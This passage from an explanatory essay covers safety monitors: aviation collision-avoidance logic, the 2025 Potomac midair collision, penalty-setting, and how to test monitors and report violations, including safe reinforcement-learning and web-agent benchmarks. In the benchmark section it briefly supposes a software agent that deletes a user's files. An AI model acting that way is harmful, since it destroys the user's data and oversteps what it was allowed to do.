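| Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters | Takes control and flies the recovery | A mission completed without interruption | Ranked requirements |

With TCAS II and ACAS X, the pilots are the main controller but also have to fly the backup manoeuvre, so an intervention works only if they follow it. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* describes a conflict over Japan 25 years ago in which the crew of a Boeing 747 at first followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS instruction. They missed another airliner by a few metres, with 677 people aboard the two aircraft. A similar conflict the following year ended in a collision over Überlingen. Needless alerts can lead pilots to ignore the system, so they are a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

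### TCAS II: a limit on altitude

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explained the system's limits after a collision in Washington. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns the pilots of a possible threat, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre on it alone. If the threat grows, a *resolution advisory* instructs them to climb or descend, and they are trained to obey immediately.

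TCAS II issues no collision-avoidance instructions below 1,100 feet above the ground when the aircraft is climbing, or below 900 feet when it is descending. Wagner describes these limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. Aircraft near a runway often pass close to each other on purpose. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that TCAS II often issues instructions during routine operations, including when one pilot is keeping clear of the other aircraft by sight. Homendy adds that the limits reflect the technology available when engineers developed the system.

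Altitude is a rough proxy for the probability that an alert is unnecessary. Below the altitude limit, TCAS II withholds the instruction no matter how likely a collision is, as if giving it there carried an infinite penalty.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 was descending towards Reagan National Airport with 64 people aboard. About 20 seconds before it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, its crew received a traffic advisory. The advisory consisted of the words "Traffic, traffic", so the crew, who were busy with the landing, would have had to check a display to find out where to look. The jet was already below 900 feet, and no instruction followed. The crew apparently saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. Everyone on the jet and all three people on the helicopter died.

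TCAS II had worked as designed. Homendy thinks the crew would probably have followed an instruction had they received one, and that doing so may have prevented the collision. The warning they did receive relied on them to find the helicopter by eye. A model she cites, based on test flights, suggests that this is unreliable. When two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that an unalerted pilot has seen the other one reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact.

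### What else failed over the Potomac

The altitude limit was one of many causes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army. A helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path, and nothing in its design kept helicopters and landing aircraft apart. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not act on it in time, and the Army did not monitor how its helicopters flew near major airports.

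On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before impact. He told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked those words. The crew had already said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, and Homendy concludes that they never knew a collision was coming.

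The controllers also faced a trade-off between safety and time. The standard separation would have been a mile and a half horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Applying it throughout would probably have meant holding helicopters frequently and sending some airliners around for another approach. Controllers instead let helicopter pilots keep their distance by sight, which requires no minimum distance. One controller testified that this practice was "paramount" to efficient operations. In 2023, the regional control centre had asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but a manager there said the request went no further because it was "too political". Investigators could question the explicit limit in TCAS II, but the controllers' trade-off had developed through habit, and no one had decided how much risk the saved time was worth.

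### Would a lower limit have helped?

The NTSB replayed the accident in simulation with newer equipment. ADS-B In, listed in the table, receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners, and ACAS Xr is a version for helicopters, still under development.

| Simulated change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Airliner has ADS-B In with spoken alerts | First alert 59 seconds before impact instead of about 20, second alert at 35 seconds |
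| Airliner has ACAS Xa with the present altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but still no instruction |
| Airliner has ACAS Xa with instructions down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 90% lower |
| Helicopter has ACAS Xr, airliner's limits unchanged | Risk of a near collision more than 50% lower |

The second and third rows separate the effect of better technology from that of a lower limit. Better technology gave the crew a little more warning, but they received an instruction only when the limit was lowered. FlightGlobal reports that Neal Suchy, the FAA's programme manager for TCAS, had made the same point at an NTSB hearing in July 2025. The new limit would still leave a gap at low altitude. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level, and an instruction would have had to come before the jet descended through 300 feet.

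These results show the benefit of a lower limit in one accident, but they don't show how many extra instructions it would produce in ordinary traffic. Between October 2021 and December 2024, before the accident, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or some 15,000 times in total. If a lower limit had produced an instruction in a tenth of these encounters, crews would have received 39 more a month, in addition to the 15 or so that TCAS II issued within ten nautical miles of the airport. Better algorithms might filter out many of the extra instructions, but someone has to measure how many.

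Presumably for this reason, the NTSB recommended in January 2026 that the FAA evaluate whether it could lower the limits in ACAS Xa, rather than simply calling for a limit of 300 feet. If the FAA can lower them, the NTSB recommended that it require the modified system on every aircraft that has to carry TCAS.

The FAA has been slow to respond to the NTSB's recommendations. In September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 as unacceptable, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*. In one dispute, the FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a requirement for ADS-B In.

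The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In, in December 2025, but it failed in the House by one vote. The House's alternative, the ALERT Act, did address the altitude limits. As introduced, it required the FAA to evaluate lower limits and a committee to consider the results. The NTSB objected that this did not fully implement its recommendation, which included retrofitting existing aircraft with the new limits if they proved safe. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that, after amendments, the NTSB said the bill properly addressed its recommendations and a House committee approved it 62 to 0. The House later passed it. On 17 November 2026, negotiators from both chambers announced an agreement in principle that includes ADS-B In. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that some details remained open and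 that Senator Ted Cruz hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year.

### ACAS X: prices for collisions and alerts

ACAS X replaces the fixed rules of TCAS II with a Markov decision process. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the approach. Designers specify how the two aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to events such as a collision, an alert or a reversed instruction. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each state. It can do this before any flight and store the results in a table for the aircraft to look up.

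A constructed example shows how penalties determine when the system issues an instruction. Two aircraft are on a collision course, 30 seconds from impact. In each ten-second step that the system waits, the aircraft have a 50% chance of moving apart on their own. The system can issue only one instruction. The probability of a collision after the instruction is 0.1% if it is issued 30 seconds before impact, 1% at 20 seconds and 20% at 10 seconds. The penalty is 1 unit for an instruction and 50 for a collision.

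The calculation runs backwards from the impact:

1. At 10 seconds, an instruction has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11. Waiting costs 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the system should issue the instruction.
2. At 20 seconds, an instruction costs 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5. Waiting leads to the 10-second decision half the time and costs 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. Again, the instruction is better.
3. At 30 seconds, an instruction costs 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 1.05. Waiting costs 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the system should wait.

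Repeating the calculation with other prices gives the following choices.

| Time of instruction | Instructions per 1,000 encounters | Collisions per 1,000 encounters | Best when one collision costs as much as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 s before impact | 1,000 | 1 | more than 125 instructions |
| 20 s before impact | 500 | 5 | 5.6 to 125 instructions |
| 10 s before impact | 250 | 50 | 3.3 to 5.6 instructions |
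| Never | 0 | 125 | fewer than 3.3 instructions |

The numbers are far worse than any real system would allow, but they show what a designer has to tune. One method is to run the finished logic on a large set of simulated encounters, count the collisions and alerts, and adjust the penalties until both counts are acceptable. Penalties found this way are chosen to meet the designer's limits and don't reflect a considered judgement of how bad a collision is. If the designer will accept no more than 600 alerts per 1,000 encounters, a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 100 pass the test equally well, because they produce identical behaviour.

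The traffic model matters as much as the relative weight given to alerts and collisions. Suppose 99% of pairs, rather than half, move apart in each ten-second step. Waiting from 30 to 20 seconds then leaves a collision risk of 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, while an immediate instruction leaves 0.1%. Waiting is better at any weighting because it causes fewer alerts and fewer collisions. If the model is wrong about how often aircraft separate on their own, it can produce bad timing that changing the weights won't correct.

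Reversing an instruction needs its own penalty. Suppose the system has told a pilot to climb, and the other aircraft then starts to climb too. Continuing to climb carries a 3% risk of collision, compared with 1% for switching to a descent. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the reversal is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 20. A high reversal penalty keeps the instructions steady, which helps pilots follow them, but leaves some avoidable collision risk. Wes Olson of Lincoln Laboratory told the NTSB hearing that ACAS X could handle unexpected manoeuvres better than TCAS II.

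In service, the instructions ACAS Xa issues depend on fixed altitude limits as well as on the penalties. It has kept these limits from TCAS II, so it too would have issued no instruction over the Potomac. A low-altitude instruction could instead carry a high but finite penalty, to reflect the danger of a needless manoeuvre near the ground. The system would then stay silent in most routine encounters but still issue an instruction when a collision was very likely. The NTSB's simulation with a 300-foot limit suggests that this is worth trying, though that test still used a fixed limit.

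### The F-16: three requirements in order

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) doesn't depend on the pilot's cooperation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio, but he did not respond in time. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

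The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot (some descriptions use "impede").
3. Prevent collisions.

The collision avoidance system ranks "do no harm" first and preventing collisions last because it could cause a crash by taking control. If its sensors wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, a recovery could fly it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project explains that the system therefore switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors. It also does not act during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. In these situations, the pilot loses collision protection so that the system does not cause an accident by intervening.

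"Do not interfere" comes second because pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and they may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* confirms that preventing a nuisance warning has priority over recovering the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of the requirements was critical to the system's acceptance.

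However, the ranking cannot be a strict priority. Taken literally, the second requirement would rule out every recovery, because a monitor can always avoid interfering by never intervening. To leave room for the third requirement, the designers defined interference using the 1.5-second margin from the tests with pilots described earlier, so the ranking depends on that threshold.

An F-16 diving at 400 knots and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 103 metres of altitude per second. The standard recovery pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Ignoring the roll and the time the pull takes to build up, the aircraft loses roughly another 145 metres before it levels out. A recovery that begins 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment therefore starts about 300 metres above flat ground, and one that begins at the last moment starts at about 145 metres. Any error in the terrain map or the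 predicted path has to stay within the difference of about 155 metres. Otherwise, the designers have to accept either some nuisance recoveries or some crashes.

Pilots can also adjust the balance themselves. The normal mode has safety buffers that suit most flights. A second mode uses the smallest buffers, which lets pilots fly low without interruptions but gives them less protection.

Soon after the system entered service in 2014, it pulled a pilot out of a steep attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. For comparison, Fabara (2012) reports 34 crashes of US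 Air Force F-16s into the ground under the pilot's control between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The record is good evidence that the system can save lives despite acting so late. But it does not show that 1.5 seconds is the best margin, because it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed to prevent. A larger margin might prevent some of the rest, but would be worse overall if it led many pilots to switch the system off.

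### Who can see the number, and who answers for it

An altitude limit is easy to inspect. Pilots can learn it, and investigators can find out within hours whether it applied in an accident. They can also simulate the accident with a different limit, as the NTSB did. But no one can tell from the figure of 900 feet how many needless alerts the limit avoids or how many collisions it allows, and a regulator could keep it for decades without stating that tradeoff.

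A penalty weight states the trade-off between the two objectives directly, but is harder to check. Its effect depends on the traffic model, and a single change can alter the system's behaviour in thousands of situations. Few pilots could tell from a table of weights what the system will do on their next approach. To judge the weights, an outsider also needs the traffic model and the resulting rates of collisions and alerts, so publishing the weights alone would seem open but reveal little.

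Ranked requirements are the easiest of the three to explain. A pilot can see from them which consideration takes priority in a conflict, and an engineer can see what to do when a sensor fails. They are less helpful for understanding the threshold that makes the ranking workable. Knowing only that non-interference outranks collision prevention, a reader could not work out whether the F-16 recovers 1.5 seconds or half a second before the last moment.

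Responsibility for the balance also differs between these systems. For TCAS II and ACAS X, the FAA approves the standards and decides which aircraft must carry the equipment, while the NTSB can only recommend changes. The designers of ACAS X are responsible for their costs and traffic model, but the regulator that accepts the resulting behaviour should be accountable for the balance. Airline passengers bear the risk and have no direct say in it. On the F-16, test pilots helped to set the margin, and the pilot in the cockpit chooses the mode. Because the pilots who gain from fewer interruptions would also die in a crash, their judgement is a better guide than it would be for an airliner.

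### Deriving a budget from a target level of safety

Designers can also take the number from a general standard, such as a *target level of safety*, which is a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, usually per flight hour. Commercial aviation has a related rule for equipment failures. Hobbs and colleagues explain that manufacturers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours.

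A designer calculates a monitor's violation budget by dividing the target accident rate by the rate of dangerous situations. If the target is one mid-air collision per billion flight hours, and an aircraft has one serious conflict every 100,000 hours, the monitor may fail in at most one of every 10,000 conflicts. The designer can then choose the design with the fewest needless alerts among those that meet this limit.

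The advantage of this method is that the target is set before anyone knows which design it will favour. But the budget depends on an estimated rate of conflicts, which can vary greatly between places. If conflicts near one airport are 100 times as frequent as estimated, a monitor that just meets the target at the estimated rate will exceed it a hundredfold there, even if the national average is within the target. The close encounters around Reagan National show why a target should also apply to individual routes and airports.

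Another objection is that failure rates add up across separate targets. If 100 independent kinds of failure each just meet a limit of one in a billion hours, their combined rate is one in 10 million hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have about five such failures annually. Someone has to set the total rate first and divide it among the systems.

A target also leaves out how much must be given up to improve safety. Designers have no reason to improve a system that already meets the target, even if the improvement would require almost no sacrifice. They may also have to make an enormous sacrifice to correct a tiny excess over the target. Basing the target on the past accident rate assumes that the rate is acceptable because people have lived with it, which is a weak justification.

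### Deriving a price from the value of a life

A value per life saved helps decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Governments that use one usually base it on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

With this invented figure, 67 deaths count as $670 million. Suppose each needless instruction makes an airliner abandon its landing, at a cost of $5,000 in fuel and delay. One collision then costs as much as 134,000 abandoned landings. If a lower altitude limit produced 39 needless instructions a month, as in the earlier estimate, those instructions would cost about $2.3 million a year. The lower limit would be worthwhile if it prevented more than one such collision in 286 years.

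This is a strong case for a lower limit, but it leaves out the danger of the manoeuvres. If one needless instruction in 134,000 led to an equally deadly crash, the cost of each instruction would double. If pilots stopped trusting the system, its benefit would fall everywhere. A price based only on lives and delay would miss both effects, so a designer should estimate them before relying on the result.

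The method also raises moral objections. How much people will pay depends on their wealth, so the method can give a lower value to the lives of poorer people unless a government applies one figure to everyone. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Passengers on one route may face a higher risk so that travellers elsewhere arrive sooner, and may never have agreed to that. Some people also regard 67 deaths in one accident as worse than 67 separate deaths, which a fixed value per life cannot reflect.

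Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the value placed on a life. According to Air Combat Command, the argument that every dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft helped win approval for the F-16 system. That argument put no value on the pilots' lives. Airliner equipment is more contested. AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* reports that several members of the House opposed the ROTOR Act because ADS-B In would cost airlines too much. Their objection implies a limit on what preventing a death is worth. Publishing that limit as a value per life would let others test the claim that the equipment costs too much.

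## Testing a monitor and reporting both objectives

Once designers have set a limit on safety violations, or decided how much added time is acceptable to avoid one, they need to find out whether a particular monitor meets that standard and how much time it adds. Both results depend on which runs they test and which controllers they compare.

### The test in five steps

1. Fix the definitions. Before seeing any results, the team writes down the unsafe set, the measure of violation, the goal, the treatment of trips that never arrive and the number of runs. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure favours its own monitor.
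2. Choose baselines. The team runs the main controller alone, the backup controller alone and a simple monitor, all from the same starting conditions as the new monitor.
3. Vary the budget or the price, and repeat the runs at each setting.
4. Plot violations against time to goal, with one point for each controller and setting.
5. Change the conditions and test again.

Running the main controller alone shows how fast the system can be and how dangerous the test is. If it completes every run without a violation, the test is too easy to show that a monitor works. Running the backup controller alone shows how much time the most cautious option takes. Comparing against a simple monitor, such as one that intervenes at a fixed distance, shows whether a more complicated one is worth the effort.

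The table gives constructed results for 3,000 trips per row. Trips that never reach the goal count as 120 seconds. The upper limit is the highest true violation rate compatible with the number of violations observed, at 95% confidence.

| Controller | Violations | Upper limit | Trips that arrive | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main controller alone | 120 | 4.6% | 100% | 10 s |
| New monitor, low price | 45 | 1.9% | 100% | 12 s |
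| New monitor, medium price | 9 | 0.52% | 99.9% | 17 s |
| Simple monitor | 24 | 1.1% | 99.8% | 19 s |
| New monitor, high price | 0 | 0.10% | 98.5% | 29 s |
| Backup controller alone | 0 | 0.10% | 0% | 120 s |

At the medium penalty, the new monitor is faster than the simple one and has fewer violations, so the team can discard the simple monitor. Testing only at the low penalty would not have settled this, because there the new monitor is faster but has more violations.

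The violation rates differ by large factors, so they suit a logarithmic scale. Such a scale can't show a rate of zero, so the team should also plot the upper limits. Trying a series of weights on the two objectives can also leave gaps in the plot, because no weighting selects an option like route 3. Varying the budget or the monitor's safety margin can fill those gaps.

In the last step, the team varies the starting states, the sensor errors, the disturbances and the main controller. The main controller matters most because it is the unproven component. A recoverable-set check works with any main controller, but a monitor trained alongside one main controller may fail with another. The test should therefore include a main controller that acts at random and one that always proposes the most dangerous action.

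### A results table, read closely

The earlier car-following results come from a larger comparison of three monitors by Miller and colleagues. One monitor simulates the main controller's path, another computes the reachable states, and the third applies a learned switching policy. Each entry below gives the share of time under the main controller, followed by the shortest time to collision in milliseconds. A negative time means a violation. The learned monitor was trained only on the first starting condition of each scenario.

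| Scenario | Simulation-based | Reachability-based | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car following, start 1 | 69.79%, 335 | 12.08%, 123 | 54.3%, 680 |
| Car following, start 2 | 65.77%, −82 | 14.76%, −19,000 | 64.9%, 617 |
| Car following, start 3 | 67.11%, −576 | 18.79%, 617 | 72.2%, 630 |
| Circular paths, 3 starts | 65 to 69%, 111 to 122 | 20 to 36%, 153 to 179 | 48 to 53%, 86 to 104 |
| Circular paths with obstacle, 3 starts | 51 to 52%, 34 to 62 | 76 to 78%, 32 to 76 | 49 to 54%, 179 to 208 |
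| Aircraft, 3 starts | 66%, 373 to 374 | 65 to 66%, 482 to 530 | 86 to 89%, 639 to 667 |
| Four followers, 1 start | not listed | 53.8%, 0.95 | 46.7%, 212 |

From the second car-following start, the simulation-based and learned monitors used the main controller almost equally often, but only the simulation-based monitor had a violation. The percentages fit single runs of about 150 steps, since 98 of 149 steps is 65.77% and 98 of 151 is 64.9%. If so, both monitors used the main controller for 98 steps, and the difference in safety came entirely from when they intervened.

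The learned monitor was not always the best. With the obstacle, the reachability-based monitor allowed much more use of the main controller without a violation, although it let the vehicle come closer to one. Miller and colleagues conclude that training found a safe but suboptimal policy there. On the circular paths without an obstacle, the simulation-based monitor beat the learned one on both measures from all three starts. These results are hard to infer from their summary, which says the learned monitor can increase use of the main controller over both rivals, often by more than 50%.

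The reachability-based monitor's violation is the most puzzling entry. According to the paper, the car-following monitors checked their predictions against a recoverable set, which should have prevented the violation. If the monitor worked as described, some assumption of the safety proof must have failed in that run; for example, the follower may have started outside the set. Even so, a violation was avoidable, because the learned monitor avoided one from the same start.

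The table does not include time to goal. The followers have no fixed destination, so the nearest equivalent would be the time spent in the target region. The table also omits how long each violation lasted. It doesn't show how the main and backup controllers performed alone, so readers cannot tell how many violations the monitors prevented. Each entry seems to come from one run, so small differences between monitors mean little.

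The table does report how long each decision took. With four followers, the reachability-based monitor averaged 876 milliseconds and the learned one about 6. A system that needs two decisions a second could not use the slower monitor on that computer.

### What a clean record proves

None of the monitors that Miller and colleagues ran in 100 random scenarios had a violation. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 3%, 100 runs would all be clean about 4.8% of the time. So 100 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3%.

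To support a violation rate below *p* with 95% confidence, a team needs *n* runs without a violation, where (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 5%. For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*.

| Rate to support | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3% | 99 |
| Below 0.8%, the budget in the route example | 373 |
| Below 0.1%, the risk on route 4 | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01%, the collision-avoidance budget of one in 10,000 conflicts | 29,956 |

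A single violation raises the number of runs needed to show a violation rate below 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740. To show a rate below one failure in a billion flight hours, the team would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log that many hours.

Arrival times are much easier to measure. If they have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, 100 runs give the mean with a standard error of half a second. The same 100 runs may not distinguish a monitor that never fails from one that fails on 2% of runs. Many published comparisons are therefore much better evidence about speed than about safety.

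A confidence limit also applies only to the conditions that the test sampled. The reachability-based monitor had no violations in its 100 random car-following scenarios, but one from the second fixed start. If such starts are more common in use than in the test, the violation rate in use could be well above 3%.

Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. A monitor with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 clean runs. If a team tests 14 versions with that rate, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The team should therefore report how many versions it tested and restart the count of clean runs after every change to the monitor.

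A proof covers every run of its model, including those too rare to appear in a test, but it holds for the real system only if the model's assumptions hold there. Desai and colleagues' drone, for example, crashed despite its proven monitor because the backup controller ran late. Testers can check these assumptions by recording, for each run, whether the sensor error stayed within its bound, every decision came on time and the system started in the recoverable set. A safety violation in a run that met every assumption points to an error in the proof or the software, while violations in other runs show what happens when the guarantee no longer applies.

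### Violations during training and in use

A learned monitor or controller may cause many violations during training, before its first test. Miller and colleagues trained theirs for 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps. A car-following run lasted at most 150 steps, so training for that scenario included more than 26,000 runs. Each run ended early if a violation occurred, but the results don't include how many runs ended this way. Those violations harmed nobody because they happened in a simulator, but if a controller learns on a real road, its training violations belong in the main results.

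Miller and colleagues evaluated the learned monitor after each round of training and kept the best performer among the versions that had been safe. A version can pass this selection by luck, so the final test needs new runs.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports more recent results from eight Safety Gymnasium environments. Its two methods, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, train the controller itself to avoid violations instead of using a monitor. When a step has a violation of size *c*, they multiply the reward for that step and all later rewards by e^(−λ*c*), which leaves 41% of those rewards when λ = 0.9 and *c* = 1. λ rises from 0 to 0.9 during the first half of training, so a violation at the very start doesn't reduce the rewards. According to the paper, this lets the controller explore unsafe regions early on.

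The table shows reward and cost per run after a million training steps, based on five training runs per method. Cost is the sum of violations, and a policy is acceptable if its average cost is at most 25. VT-MPO builds on MPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint.

| Environment | VT-MPO: reward, cost | AS-SAC: reward, cost | MPO: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 829, 1.3 | 2,779, 0.4 | 1,136, 254 |
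| HalfCheetah | 2,021, 1.6 | 2,608, 0.2 | 8,654, 979 |
| Humanoid | 2,683, 0.3 | 5,549, 0.0 | 2,395, 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1,293, 0.2 | 681, 3.5 | 1,643, 410 |
| CarButton | 15.5, 303 | 0.1, 311 | 26.0, 250 |
| PointGoal | 15.6, 59.6 | 25.6, 57.6 | 28.0, 56.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.0, 7.3 | 26.6, 22.6 | 1.1, 10.8 |
| PointPush | 1.8, 13.4 | −0.3, 80.7 | 6.3, 36.3 |

Neither method found an acceptable policy in CarButton or PointGoal, where both had slightly higher average costs than the unconstrained algorithm. AS-SAC also failed in PointPush. In the first four environments, which limit a legged machine's speed, both methods stayed far below the cost limit.

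The last column shows that MPO met the limit in Humanoid and RacecarCircle without any constraint, so meeting it there is weak evidence that VT-MPO prevents violations. VT-MPO's reward in RacecarCircle was tiny, but MPO's was no higher, so caution may not explain it. AS-SAC earned a far higher reward in that environment, with a cost of 22.6. The uncertainty around that cost is 11.6, so the true average could be above the limit.

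Longer training helped in PointGoal. After 3 million steps, AS-SAC reached a reward of 18.1 at a cost of 23.3, though the uncertainty in the cost again extended past the limit. In CarButton, its cost fell to 4.0 but its reward was −1.6, so it met the limit without doing the task. VT-MPO still exceeded the limit in both environments.

The paper also tested AS-SAC with λ, the weight on violations, fixed throughout training, and the results show why one setting is not enough. In HalfCheetah, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the cost from 2.2 to 0.3 and the reward from 2,918 to 2,766, a normal trade-off. In PointGoal, the same change raised the cost from 22.9 to 69.4, with a reward close to zero at both settings, so a heavier weight on violations does not always make a controller safer.

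All these policies can still have violations because the limit applies to an average. The paper says its methods offer no hard guarantee and recommends adding a shield or similar mechanism where an application needs such a guarantee.

### Scores that combine both objectives

A single score makes it easy to rank controllers, but it can hide the facts that a buyer or regulator needs. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use the ratio

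percentage fall in cost / percentage fall in reward,

with both falls measured against SAC without safety constraints. A ratio of 2 means that each 1% of lost reward bought a 2% reduction in cost. Their own method, SafeQIL, learns from 40 runs by a human driver.

The table covers a task in which a simulated car pushes an object. The ratios of the three learned policies to SAC come from the paper. The human driver's ratio and the last column were calculated from the paper's results using the same formula. The baseline for the last column is one of the paper's unconstrained PPO policies.

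| Policy | Reward | Cost | Ratio against SAC | Ratio against PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 1.50 | 245.36 | baseline | |
| PPO | 0.72 | 238.63 | | baseline |
| ICRL | 1.15 | 178.81 | 1.16 | −0.42 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 87.97 | 1.30 | −11.4 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57.20 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Human driver | 7.46 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

With SAC as the baseline, ICRL's ratio of safety gain to lost reward is more than twice SafeQIL's, although its cost is three times as high. ICRL gave up so little reward that even a modest safety gain produced a good ratio. An operator with a cost limit of 100 would have to reject ICRL, but the ratio does not show this.

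The human driver has by far the highest reward and no violations, yet gets the lowest score against SAC because its reward is higher than SAC's, which makes the ratio negative. With PPO as the baseline, ICRL and SAC-GAIL also get negative ratios, and SafeQIL moves into first place. The ratio is also very unstable when two rewards are close. SAC-GAIL's reward is only 0.04 above PPO's, and if it were 0.04 below, the ratio would change from −11.4 to 11.4.

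Papadopoulos and Vouros print the rewards and costs beside the ratios, so readers can spot these problems. They also calculate a more cautious ratio that penalises results that vary between training runs. In another task, using this ratio reversed the order of SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL. A ratio may help summarise a trade-off between policies that all lose some reward and meet the same safety limit, but it should not be used to decide which policies are acceptable.

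Some benchmarks instead count only completions without a violation. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests software agents on website tasks, calls its score *Completion under Policy*, where a "policy" is a rule the agent must obey. The agent gets credit only if it completes the whole task and breaks no rule. A more lenient version gives credit for partial progress under the same rules.

This score doesn't need a baseline, and an agent can't raise it by refusing every task or by finishing tasks through forbidden actions. But, like the chance of a safe arrival, it treats all failures alike. Two agents that each complete 60 of 100 tasks without a violation score 60%, even if one hands the rest back to the user and the other deletes the user's files. *ST-WebAgentBench* therefore also reports a *Risk Ratio*, which measures violations separately for each type of rule.

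The score also ignores time unless each task has a deadline, and the choice of deadline can change the ranking. With a limit of 15 seconds, route 2 has the best score of the four routes, 99%, while routes 3 and 4 score zero. With a limit of 25 seconds, route 3 is best, at 99.3%. Plotting the share of trips completed without a violation against time avoids the need to choose one deadline. The report still needs a separate violation rate, because the plot does not distinguish a late vehicle from one that has crashed.

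### A reporting template

The example entries describe the new monitor at its medium price. They are invented, like the test results above.

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions, fixed before the test | A violation is any gap below 5 m; arrival means standing in the bay; trips that never arrive count as 120 s |
| Versions | Monitor 3, main controller 7, backup controller 2; the team tested two earlier monitors |
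| Runs | 3,000 independent simulated trips, with traffic drawn from a stated model |
| Violations in use | 9 trips, or 0.3%; upper limit 0.52% at 95% confidence; smallest gap 4.1 m |
| Arrival and time | 2,997 trips arrived; mean time 17 s; 95% of trips took less than 26 s |
| Baselines | Main controller alone: 120 violations, 10 s. Backup alone: 0 violations, no arrivals. Simple monitor: 24 violations, 19 s |
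| Other settings | Low price: 45 violations, 12 s. High price: 0 violations, 29 s |
| Changed conditions | Worst case was fog: 31 violations in 3,000 trips, 22 s |
| Assumptions of the proof | Failed in 14 trips, which included all 9 violations |
| Violations during training | 1,900 in 26,000 simulated runs; no training on real roads |
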